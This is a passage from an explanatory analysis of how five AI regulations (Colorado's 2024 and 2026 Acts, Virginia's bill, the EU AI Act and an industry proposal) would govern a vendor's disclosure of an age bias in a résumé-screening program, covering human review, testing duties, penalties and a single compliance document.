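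Line 6 divides "human oversight" into tasks that a manager can assign and check. Colorado's 2026 Act lets rejected applicants request a human review. The reviewer must not default to the program's output, and can find the program's intended use and limitations in the other lines. If the hospital reports a wider age gap than the company found, the company then knows about it and must tell its other customers in Colorado. The hospital's lawyers may dislike this line, since a record of the gap could also help a rejected applicant in court.

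The company could write all of this from its own files. It had to imagine someone else's use only to include the word "nursing", which "any other job" would have covered anyway. A competitor would learn little from the statement beyond the size of the training set. The greater risk to the company is losing sales, because a buyer who reads line 4 may choose a rival whose statement is vague.

### What the rules share and where they part

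All five rules require developers to disclose at least some of the harm they have measured in uses they intended. The vague statement would probably violate each rule that applies, because it omits the age gap. A weakness the rules share is that none clearly requires the sentence "we have not tested it on applicants with disabilities", which the company could easily write.

The five rules would require different disclosures if the company had never compared younger and older applicants. Résumés contain graduation years and long work histories, so a careful developer would still expect an age effect. Colorado's 2024 Act, Virginia's bill and the EU AI Act would each require the company to mention that risk. The associations' proposal and Colorado's 2026 Act would not require it to report anything about age.

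If a salesperson had offered the program to the hospital for hiring nurses, hiring nurses would be an intended use under all five rules. The EU AI Act would then require the company to test the program for that use, but Colorado's 2026 Act and the associations' proposal would not.

The penalty for leaving out the age result also varies. Virginia's bill set a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, or $1,000 to $10,000 for a wilful one, plus legal costs. These penalties are well below the maximum in Colorado's 2024 Act. Under the 2026 Act, the company could not count on being given time to cure the violation, because it could hardly deny knowing a result it had measured itself.

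A company that sells in several places can write one document to the strictest standard. The EU's instructions for use would need details beyond the six lines, such as accuracy metrics and maintenance, but they would cover most of what Colorado's 2026 Act requires. The associations' draft would have encouraged using a single document by accepting documentation written for another law if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect.
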